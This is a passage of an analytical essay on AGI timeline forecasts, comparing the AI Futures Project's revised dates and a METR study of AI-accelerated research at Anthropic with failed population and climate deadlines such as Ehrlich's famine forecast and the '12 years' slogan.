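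In a discussion of Elmore's complaints about timelines, one commenter feared that an investor who believed in short timelines but not in the danger would rush to fund the AI race. Another commenter, who had published a paper on timelines, replied that they had worried about this before publishing, but that it hadn't really happened. In their experience, very few people sincerely expect AI that could impose a global dictatorship within five years without being frightened by it. Venture capitalists tend to take short timelines as a forecast of huge revenue growth, and since most can't afford a stake in the biggest AI companies, they look for start-ups that build products on existing models. The second commenter saw no jump in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia when the paper came out.

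This testimony is useful, though the author has an interest in the answer and acknowledged that the people who got in touch were not representative. A single paper would have to be extraordinarily influential to visibly move Nvidia's share price, so the lack of a jump is weak evidence about the effect of years of publicity. Start-ups that build on existing models also pay the large companies for access, so some of the investors' money goes to those companies anyway.

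A sceptic of near AGI provided some support for the author's view. In the December 2025 post about an AI bubble, the sceptic claims that effective altruists share the optimism driving AI investment. But in the comments, they reported reading every analyst report they could find without seeing AGI treated as a serious consideration. The analysts expected AI to be used for chatbots, customer service and faster office work. If investors were pricing AI companies on that basis, dates for AGI can't have been driving much of the investment, at least at that time.

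The safety field may have had much more influence on a few founders and early backers. Peter Thiel, for example, met a founder of DeepMind at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 LessWrong essay, claims that the Center for Applied Rationality, an offshoot of the same institute, played a key part in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI. If these accounts are right, the belief that AGI was possible and enormously important was probably enough to motivate them, and a precise date may have added little.

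### Tired supporters

*Consider chilling out in 2028* also makes the fullest case that constant urgency wears people out. Its writer has been part of the community around LessWrong since 2011 and thinks the community has followed much the same strategy for about two decades, which is to frighten people into donating, doing alignment research or frightening others.

In the essay's analogy, alarming people trapped in a burning house makes sense because they need to act at once. If the house is instead sinking into quicksand over decades, they are in just as much danger, but nobody can stay alarmed for that long. They end up exhausted as well as trapped, especially if nothing they do seems to help. The writer has also seen frightened people treat outsiders with contempt and deceive others about what their projects were for.

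The comparison explains why a mistaken date could hurt supporters even if the danger is real. It doesn't show how many supporters burn out or whether near dates are to blame, since people who work on climate change or in hospitals burn out too. The writer theorizes that some members project early childhood trauma onto the world, but concedes that this would be hard to disprove. Surveying people who have left AI safety about why they left and when they had expected AGI would be more informative.

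The writer proposes that if the world in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, the community should pause and rethink its focus on doom. The idea is borrowed from the stop-loss order, which automatically sells an investment if its price falls to a set level. One reader replied that 2028 is the wrong year, because most people with fairly short timelines consider 2032 to 2037 the most likely period and expect nothing terrible by 2028. The objection is sound, but it leaves supporters facing another decade of alarm, which was the writer's worry. Exhaustion depends on how long people feel they are in an emergency, so a group could take the essay's advice about morale without changing its forecast.

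In *AI Timelines and Human Psychology*, a 2025 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, AI safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse described a "fast world" of alarming graphs and a "slow world" of friends, films and the pub. She compared staying in the fast world to holding a hand in ice water. She thinks people should plan for short timelines at work, but in her private life she tries to act as if the world in 50 years will look much like today's. She considers it sensible to save money and make slow career bets, since short timelines could be wrong.

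She also sees why the field might neglect long projects even if everyone wanted a balance. Ideally, some people would work on projects that produce results in two years and others on projects that take five, ten or more. But few want to spend years on something they think has a 50% chance of being useless. These choices are understandable, but together they could leave the field with nobody trained for 2040. Employers and funders can partly correct this by offering secure, well-paid posts for slow work, though that would cost more than telling people such work matters.

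### Which mistakes can people undo?

The invented newcomer could also work for three years and then study if AGI hasn't arrived. If AGI takes 15 years, they produce 3 units before studying and 21 afterwards, or 24 in total. That is 6 fewer than if they had studied right away, but 9 more than if they had never studied.

With this option available, starting work now is better than studying right away if the chance of the early case is above 67%. If early work counts double, the threshold falls to 50%. So the commenter who sees a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years could reasonably tell some newcomers to start now, provided they do reconsider later. Reconsidering may be hard for someone who by then has a family, a salary and colleagues who still expect AGI in three years.

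Lawsen pointed out that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one. If AGI looks imminent, a student can drop out and help, which makes studying less risky. With a year's warning, the invented student could produce one unit even if AGI came early, which raises the threshold for starting now from 67% to 75%. But if the first convincing sign is AGI itself, the student will have no time to switch. People who plan for an early date have an advantage here, because if AGI comes late they will have years to notice their mistake.

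A field can't change course as easily as a person. If universities don't create posts in 2027, a funder that decides in 2032 that AGI is further off will have fewer trained researchers to support. It can guard against this by funding some posts and doctoral places now, even if it expects AGI fairly soon. This needn't take much from urgent work, because money probably isn't what limits that work if timelines are short. The greater demand is on the time of senior researchers, whom the urgent projects also need.

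The effects of publicity are the hardest to reverse. Supporters who burn out may recover and return, but if a safety group helps convince a government that AI will decide the next war, it can't make officials forget that by publishing a later median forecast for AGI. A revised forecast also won't recover investors' money that AI companies have already spent on chips. Safety groups therefore have reason to consider who will hear a date before announcing it, even when they are confident it is right.

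## What happened when climate and population campaigners set dates?

Campaigners against population growth and climate change set dates long before AI safety groups did, and several of those dates have passed. Their history gives some idea of what could happen to AI safety groups if 2029 passes without AGI. Critics of deadlines often say that a missed date destroys trust, but some of the best-known criticisms include no measurement of trust.

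### Famine in the 1970s

The most famous failed forecast is in *The Population Bomb*, by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968). He declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and, in the first edition, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In the revised edition of 1971, he extended the period to "the 1970s and 1980s". He also expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to starve in every year of the 1970s, and far more before the end of the century.

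In a 1971 speech, Ehrlich said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026). England's survival doesn't refute a 50% forecast, but it is hard to see what could have justified those odds.

The predicted death toll is hard to check, partly because the United Nations keeps no official count of deaths from hunger. Ehrlich cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year, and he noted that hungry people usually die of some disease first. At that rate, 200 to 400 million people would have died over 20 years without any new famine. In 2009 he suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, according to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, but that figure covers 40 years instead of 20.

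Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, a claim that is much easier to check. Ten million extra deaths a year, in a world of about 3.7 billion people, would have raised the rate by almost 3 per 1,000. Instead, it fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90. There were terrible famines, for instance in Bangladesh in 1974 and Ethiopia in the 1980s, but most of the world had more to eat. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a scathing obituary, puts the undernourished share of people in developing countries at 37% around 1970 and 8.2% in 2024.

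Much of the improvement came from the Green Revolution, in which governments and research institutes supplied poorer countries with high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery. Ehrlich knew about the new crops but thought they could help for "only a decade or two". Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 for leading the work, also called the Green Revolution a temporary reprieve in his Nobel lecture, according to Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*.

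Ehrlich was also wrong about births. He saw no sign that poor countries would move to smaller families, as rich ones had. By Reason's count, more than half of all countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady in the long run. The world's population has kept growing, as Ehrlich predicted, from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion, but he was wrong about whether farmers could feed it.

### A bet on five metals

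In 1980 Ehrlich made a bet with Julian Simon, an economist who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful. Ehrlich and his colleagues picked $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible losses had no limit. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost about 58% of its real value.

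Ehrlich's defenders reply that Simon was lucky with the decade. Down To Earth reports that the prices of these metals rose in the decades before 1980 and again in the 1990s. The claim about the 1990s is doubtful, since the big rise came in the 2000s, but the general objection is sound. The price of tin over ten years depends on recessions and new mines as well as on how much tin is left, so Ehrlich could well have won over a different period.

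Ehrlich had agreed to the wager, though, and had chosen the metals himself. His better excuse is that metal prices reveal very little about hunger or the environment, and he said he would have preferred an environmental measure. The wager is weak evidence about whether the world is running out of anything, but the death rate is much stronger evidence against his famine forecast.

### Who paid for the mistake?

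Ehrlich kept his standing as a scientist. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) calls him a giant in his field, and the MacArthur Foundation's *About Paul's Work* calls him a pioneer in alerting the public to overpopulation. Some of this esteem comes from his research on butterflies and evolution, so it doesn't show that other scientists excused the forecast. Broadcasters didn't drop him either. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t*, a hostile column, complains that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than two dozen times and that *60 Minutes* still treated him as an authority in 2023.

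Paul Ehrlich never fully took the forecast back. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and his wife Anne argued that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* had become even more important. Late in life he conceded he would give some parts "different emphasis", according to the Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*.

Paul Ehrlich's name became shorthand for false alarms among his critics. In November 2026, a leading scientific journal published a tribute that called him a visionary. Demsas (2026) objected in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the tribute gave his most influential book a single paragraph. Rotter (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, attacked him on a climate-sceptic website for never admitting his mistake. In an essay in Palladium, Landau-Taylor places him in a line of failed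 prophets that leads to today's fear of AI.

Opponents of climate scientists and AI researchers cite Ehrlich's failed forecast against them, so a failed date can hurt people who had nothing to do with it. It is harder to say how much it hurts them, since regular readers of a climate-sceptic website probably already distrusted environmentalists.

Zero Population Growth, an organisation Ehrlich helped to found, still operates as Population Connection. Population Connection's *Letters to the Editor, September 2026* (2026) printed readers' responses to Ehrlich's death, on a website that also offers volunteering, teaching materials and several ways to donate. The reasons the website gives for concern about population include climate change, women's empowerment, lost biodiversity and pollution, none of which depends on a famine in the 1970s. A group can evidently survive a founder's failed forecast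 if it has other reasons to exist. Population Connection's membership and income over the decades would show whether the forecast cost it support.

The people most harmed had no say in the forecast. Ehrlich had called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Demsas reports that the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, and sometimes withheld ration cards from those who refused. In Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and elsewhere, health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive devices they inserted into women, according to a journalist quoted by the Los Angeles Times. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) concludes that his emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. These governments had reasons of their own, so nobody can say how many of the sterilisations would have happened without Ehrlich's book. Doctors often can't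 reverse a sterilisation, even if a forecaster later revises the date.

### How 2030–2052 became "12 years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that the world was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate. Newspapers announced that the world had 12 years to prevent catastrophe. The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg and the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez repeated the claim.

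*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to that range, which runs from 12 to 34 years after 2018. The slogan uses only the 12. The IPCC called the range "likely", which means a chance of at least two in three. If the remaining chance was split evenly between earlier and later dates, there was at most about a one in six chance of reaching 1.5°C before 2030. The middle of the range was 2041. Campaigners who quoted only the 12 left out how unlikely that date was, much as a fundraiser would by shortening a forecast of "10% by 2028" to "by 2028".

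The slogan also left out the condition that warming would continue at the same rate, and it referred to a catastrophe instead of a temperature. Finally, it turned the year in which the world might reach 1.5°C of warming into a deadline for action.

The same IPCC report partly supports the slogan. It found that in scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by around 45% between 2010 and 2030. That is a real reason to care about 2030, but the figure is the cut needed to meet a chosen target, and it doesn't imply that catastrophe follows if emissions fall more slowly.

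Some coverage still omits the range. In 2025, Grist interviewed Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer and one of Asayama's co-authors, about the dangers of climate deadlines. Grist wrote that the IPCC had estimated the world would cross the threshold in 2030, which was only the earliest date in the range.

That early date may still turn out to be right, or even too late. The world's average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, and two studies the following year concluded that this was probably the start of a lasting breach. The IPCC now measures warming by 20-year averages, so it may take years to confirm when the world passed 1.5°C. The slogan's claim of catastrophe was therefore weaker than its date. Hulme told Grist that no scientific analysis has found a "cliff edge" at 1.5°C or 2°C, and that both are round numbers somebody had to choose.

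### Why some climate researchers oppose deadlines

Asayama and colleagues, including Hulme and the policy researcher Oliver Geden, explain how such a deadline arises. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining the term. From the mid-1990s, policymakers increasingly took 2°C of warming as the limit, and the 2015 Paris Agreement added 1.5°C as a more ambitious aim. Scientists had meanwhile found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so they could convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget. Dividing the remaining budget by yearly emissions gives the time left, and two research institutes put countdown clocks on their websites.

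Converting a carbon budget into a date makes the problem easier to grasp, since most people understand a date better than a billion tonnes of gas. But the date moves further away when policy succeeds in cutting emissions, and opponents can then complain that campaigners have moved it again. For example, if the remaining budget were 400 billion tonnes and the world emitted 40 billion tonnes a year (invented figures), a countdown clock would show ten years, and halving emissions would change that to twenty.

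Asayama and colleagues also worry about less honest ways to gain time. Policymakers could allow temperatures to exceed the limit temporarily and count only the date by which they come back down. They could also use solar geoengineering, which reflects some sunlight away from the Earth, to cool the planet quickly without reducing emissions. This would only borrow time, because somebody would later have to remove huge amounts of carbon from the air. Asayama and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people who are short of something borrow too much of it.

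They also fear that emergency language could have political side effects. Once a parliament has declared an emergency, other people can use the declaration to justify geoengineering or authoritarian rule. A countdown also encourages governments to judge a policy by whether it meets the target and neglect whether it is fair. It appeals mostly to people who are already worried and puts others off.

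Their remaining objection is that the deadline could damage scientists' credibility. Climate damage tends to be gradual and intermittent, so when the deadline passes and the world looks much the same, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. Asayama and colleagues therefore wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan publicly, because they thought its silence, and that of most climate scientists, looked like agreement.

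This is a commentary, and most of the harms it describes had not yet happened when it appeared. Its account of where the slogan came from is persuasive. It goes too far in concluding that deadlines are "at once both ineffectual and self-defeating", because it also credits the news coverage with prompting school strikes, civil disobedience and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Hulme was more measured in 2025, when he allowed that the 1.5°C goal may have helped to mobilise people at first. By then he mainly worried that people who believed in a cliff edge would decide, once past it, that they had failed and there was no point in continuing.

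### Three years to safeguard the climate

Other climate deadlines have passed. In 2006 Al Gore warned that the world would reach a point of no return unless it took drastic measures within ten years. *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) gives two more examples. In 2008 Prince Charles gave the world 18 months to stop a disaster, and the campaigner Andrew Simms set a 100-month countdown that ended in 2016.

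Deadlines for a point of no return are hard to judge as right or wrong. A world that had passed one in 2016 might have looked normal that year, so the date Gore chose could never clearly prove him right, and the lack of a visible disaster doesn't prove him wrong.

The 2017 *Nature* essay "Three years to safeguard our climate" was much easier to check because it set specific targets for 2020. Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement for the United Nations, was its lead author, and more than 60 other people signed it. When the three years ran out in June 2020, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* compared the targets with the latest figures.

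| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| No new coal-fired power stations approved after 2020 | 68 gigawatts of coal capacity added in 2019, with more planned |
| Cities upgrade at least 3% of buildings a year to zero or near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% renovated to any standard in 2019 |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
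| At least $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |
| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | Perhaps $255 billion in 2019 |

The world was on course to meet only the main target, that emissions should be falling by 2020, and that was because the pandemic had shut down much of the economy. By mid-June emissions had already climbed back to within 5% of their 2019 average. Several other targets were too vague to check. The target for heavy industry, for example, was to be "developing and publishing plans", but the essay didn't specify how many companies or what plans.

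Legal Planet treats the essay as another alarmist deadline that will damage environmentalists' credibility, and puts it alongside Ehrlich's predictions of famine. The comparison is unfair to Figueres and her co-authors. Ehrlich predicted something that didn't happen, whereas they asked for action that governments and companies didn't take. They forecast that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions failed to fall by 2020, and for 1.5°C that now looks about right. Their mistake was being far too hopeful about what three years could achieve, rather than raising a false alarm, though it could still make people ignore their next appeal.

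### Reach is not trust

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe dating back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The predicted dates for 48 of them had passed by the end of 2020, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a news release from their university, Carnegie Mellon. Fischbeck noted that all 48 were wrong, and that many were made without acknowledging any uncertainty about the date.

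The record of 48 failures out of 48 can't show that the other 31 forecasts are wrong because, as with Palladium's list of failed prophecies, nobody would be left to record a forecast that came fully true. It does show that a forecaster who names a year for the apocalypse should expect to be wrong in public.

Their most useful finding is that apocalyptic forecasts that mention uncertainty have a smaller presence online, and that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than non-scientists do. The public is therefore more likely to come across a confident forecast from someone with less expertise. This suggests how a field of careful forecasters could become known for its least careful dates without anyone intending it. It doesn't prove that the caveats themselves reduce attention, since celebrities and politicians get more coverage than scientists whatever they say.

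Rode and Fischbeck measured how far the forecasts spread, not whether people stopped believing forecasters afterwards. Asayama and colleagues, Hayes and Legal Planet all warn of lost trust without measuring it. Researchers could ask the same people how much they trust climate scientists before and after a well-publicised date passes, and compare those who had heard of the date with those who hadn't. They could also run an experiment, which might be quicker, telling some participants about a failed forecast and others about a forecast that gave a range, then testing whether each group believes a new warning from the same source.

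Such a study would also need to separate trust in the forecaster from trust in the field. Ehrlich's career suggests that a wrong forecast can affect the two differently, since he kept receiving honours while opponents used his mistake against other environmentalists.

### When a warning comes false because people listened

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the forecast will look wrong even though the warning worked. This gives campaigners a good general defence of failed warnings, but it excuses a particular forecast only if the forecaster said or implied that the disaster could be prevented, and people's actions then prevented it.

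Ehrlich's famine forecast fails on the first point. He wrote that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He accepted that growing more food could save many lives, but he called this a stay of execution unless countries also controlled their populations. Farmers were already adopting the new varieties of wheat and rice when he wrote, so they weren't responding to his book. Lower birth rates couldn't have prevented the famines he forecast for the 1970s either, because most of the people who needed food that decade had already been born.

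The defence better suits another of his predictions, that smog in Los Angeles and New York would kill some 200,000 people a year. Air in American cities became much cleaner. Palladium counts fear of pollution among the failed prophecies, but it also reports that most wealthy countries made industry clean up during the 1970s. Warnings about pollution probably helped bring about the laws that required this. His number could still have been far too high, but nobody can know what would have happened without those laws.

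The world seems to be reaching 1.5°C of warming at or before the early end of the IPCC's range, so the 12-year slogan can't so far be defended by saying that action prevented the predicted outcome. The range assumed warming would continue at the same rate, so faster emissions cuts could have made 2030 look too early. The same defence fails for the 2017 essay, because governments and companies missed its targets.

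Deadlines may also have done good by building movements, whether or not the dates were right. Hayes, who is otherwise critical of emergency language, credits it with much of the political action on climate, "or at least talk of" it. Britain made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal requirement in June 2019, a few weeks after its parliament declared an emergency. It is uncertain how much the "12 years" slogan contributed. Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC's report, and the report would have influenced ministers even without the slogan.

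Mobilising people is a doubtful excuse for Ehrlich's mistaken forecasts about population, because a mistaken forecast can do more harm when it mobilises more people. His warnings helped put population growth on the agenda of governments around the world, some of which responded with coercion.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The 12-year slogan is the closest parallel to AI timelines because it began with a range from a respectable source. Journalists and activists repeated the early end of that range until it became the only number most people knew. The same could easily happen to a forecast that gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028. Forecasters can resist this by correcting the people who quote them, as *AI 2027* tried to do when it moved its caveats to the front.

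Ehrlich resembles people with short AI timelines less than critics of AI safety tend to assume, because he erred by expecting too little of technology and they expect a great deal of it. If the lesson of his wager is that inventors usually outdo the pessimists, that is, if anything, a reason to expect AGI sooner. It also counts against the claim that AI will be dangerous, since inventors might find ways to make it safe.

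Hulme's strongest objection to climate deadlines is that warming is an incremental risk with no cliff edge. But Yudkowsky and others who fear human extinction from AI think that risk does have a cliff edge. They expect the world to seem fairly normal until somebody builds a superintelligence, and then a catastrophe with no chance to recover. If they are right, a countdown represents the problem fairly, although nobody knows how long it should be. Hulme's objection still applies in full to gradual harms from AI, such as lost jobs.

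AI safety groups would also find it hard to claim that a prediction failed because people heeded the warning. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, PauseAI could take credit only if governments had restricted AGI development. A group that trains researchers or studies alignment couldn't take credit, since its work isn't meant to delay AGI. It would have a better claim if AGI arrived and did no harm, because safety research might be the reason. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether a disaster would have happened without that research.

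When a predicted date for AGI passes, it may not even be clear whether the prediction was wrong. Climate scientists can argue about averages, but they share a way to measure temperature. People already disagree about whether existing systems count as AGI, so in 2030 a group that had predicted it for 2029 could point to some impressive system and claim to have been right, while sceptics would point to whatever that system still couldn't do. A government or donor that had acted on the date would have no agreed way to decide between them.

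If AI progress clearly stalls before then, opponents will have an easy example. They may use it against groups like MIRI that never named a year, just as Ehrlich's critics bring up the famines he predicted to argue against people who study the climate.

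## What happened when well-known short forecasts were revised?

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write *AI 2027*, has publicly moved its dates several times, first later and then earlier, before they arrived. Ehrlich, by contrast, never fully took back his forecast of famine. The project's revisions are a useful test of the charge that short timelines serve fundraising, because the same few people keep publishing dates for milestones they have defined.

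### To 2030 and back

The project uses three main milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human ones without any AI. The last is top-expert-dominating AI, a demanding version of AGI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

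| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Colleagues' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own improvement) | 2028 | Later in the 2020s or early 2030s |
| Early 2026 | AGI | 2030 | – |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Eli Lifland: early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Lifland: mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | Brendan Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
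| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Lifland: about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 for all the authors |

The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained there that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working on it. The 2030 figure for AGI is Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's forecast.

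The automated coder is the only milestone with comparable dates in three successive forecasts. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median dates for it earlier by about two years. Their uncertainty remained much larger than that shift. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

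### "Officially postponed"

In late 2025 the forecast timelines were getting longer, and Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*. Marcus took this as vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He had called the scenario a work of fiction when it appeared, and he now wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was".

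Kokotajlo's revision didn't support that conclusion. His early-2026 forecast, as Ord presents it, still gave a 27% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, just before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Marcus was right that the most famous forecaster of short timelines had moved closer to his view, but Marcus's own date was also overconfident.

He also repeated his complaint that such scenarios are free marketing for AI companies. If he is right, the project hurt the companies' publicity by moving its forecast to later dates.

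According to Marcus, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods", which suggests that at least one official had taken the scenario seriously. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026), relaying an article in the *Guardian*, reports that Vice-President JD Vance had also referred to the scenario in an interview in May 2025.

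A December 2025 feature in *MIT Technology Review* connects the wider change of mood to talk of an AI bubble and to GPT-5, the OpenAI model that had disappointed many people in August 2025. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an excerpt that the feature's author published in Obsolete, quotes Krishnan calling imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". It also quotes David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, saying "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The excerpt doesn't date either remark or tie it to Kokotajlo's revision, and nobody could have proved a forecast for 2027 or 2028 wrong in 2025.

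The feature drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, most of whom said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year. Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher, was thankful for the extra time. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Toner said AGI would still be hugely important if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years. Interviewees still worried about their standing in Washington and feared that officials would overreact to a few months of disappointment and abandon progress on regulation. Kokotajlo called the tweets by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

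Russell's answer works for people who never relied on an early date. It is less convincing from anyone who used 2027 to get the attention of an official, who may reasonably ask how urgent the problem still is if the year was the reason given for urgency and the forecast has since changed.

Journalists then made the new dates sound later than Kokotajlo's own. According to HotNews.ro, the *Guardian* reported in January 2026 that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) gave similar dates and described the group as "backpedaling". The early 2030s fits Lifland's median for the automated coder, but Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Someone who read only the headlines would have seen the forecast jump from 2027 to the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median had moved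 by perhaps two years, and nothing the group published with the scenario had put it as early as 2027.

### Why the dates came forward again

The forecasts started to shorten within three months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons, most of which concern the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. METR had updated its measurements, and new models were continuing the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

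Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human three years, but he changed this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Three years is about 1.6 doublings longer than one year, so with a steady four-month doubling time, this change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier. His median moved by roughly a year and a half in total, so about a third of the change may have come from his impression of a single model. That impression is a legitimate kind of evidence, but outsiders can't easily check it.

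The group had meanwhile graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive in about May 2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which would move the same event to between mid-2027 and early 2028. By both estimates, events were moving more slowly than the scenario predicted, though the gap was smaller than its critics supposed.

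The August forecast also used a new method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. He also gave weight to other methods, and his final median was half a year earlier.

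Today's uplift is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A METR study cited in the August post found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic surveyed its own employees, who reported an average of 4. If the true figure were 1.2, the formula would give May 2029, a year later than with Kokotajlo's 2. The forecasters noted that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but the forecasters' own estimate still depends partly on how useful those employees find their employer's product.

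The same turn overtook Wiblin's February 2026 video on why experts' timelines had lengthened.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The largest revision followed a METR report of 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR's researchers saw data on computing power and results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff about 15 times.

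They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR calculated that the second rate was 1.9 times the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

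Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research.

METR also listed reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

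Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Taylor complained in 2019 about an organisation that gave much the same reason for not explaining its forecast. The public is better placed this time, because independent researchers saw the evidence and could disclose that Anthropic had removed it, though the public still has to trust those researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that Congress ask for the full version, and endorsed a proposal to subpoena the company.

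KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic planned to list on the stock market later that month, so the company had something to gain from the timing. Rapid progress could attract investors, though a report that the company may be losing the ability to pace itself could also alarm them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it studies give it access to their models. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, and a company that wanted to use speed as publicity would more likely have overstated it.

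### From a faster year to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the update.

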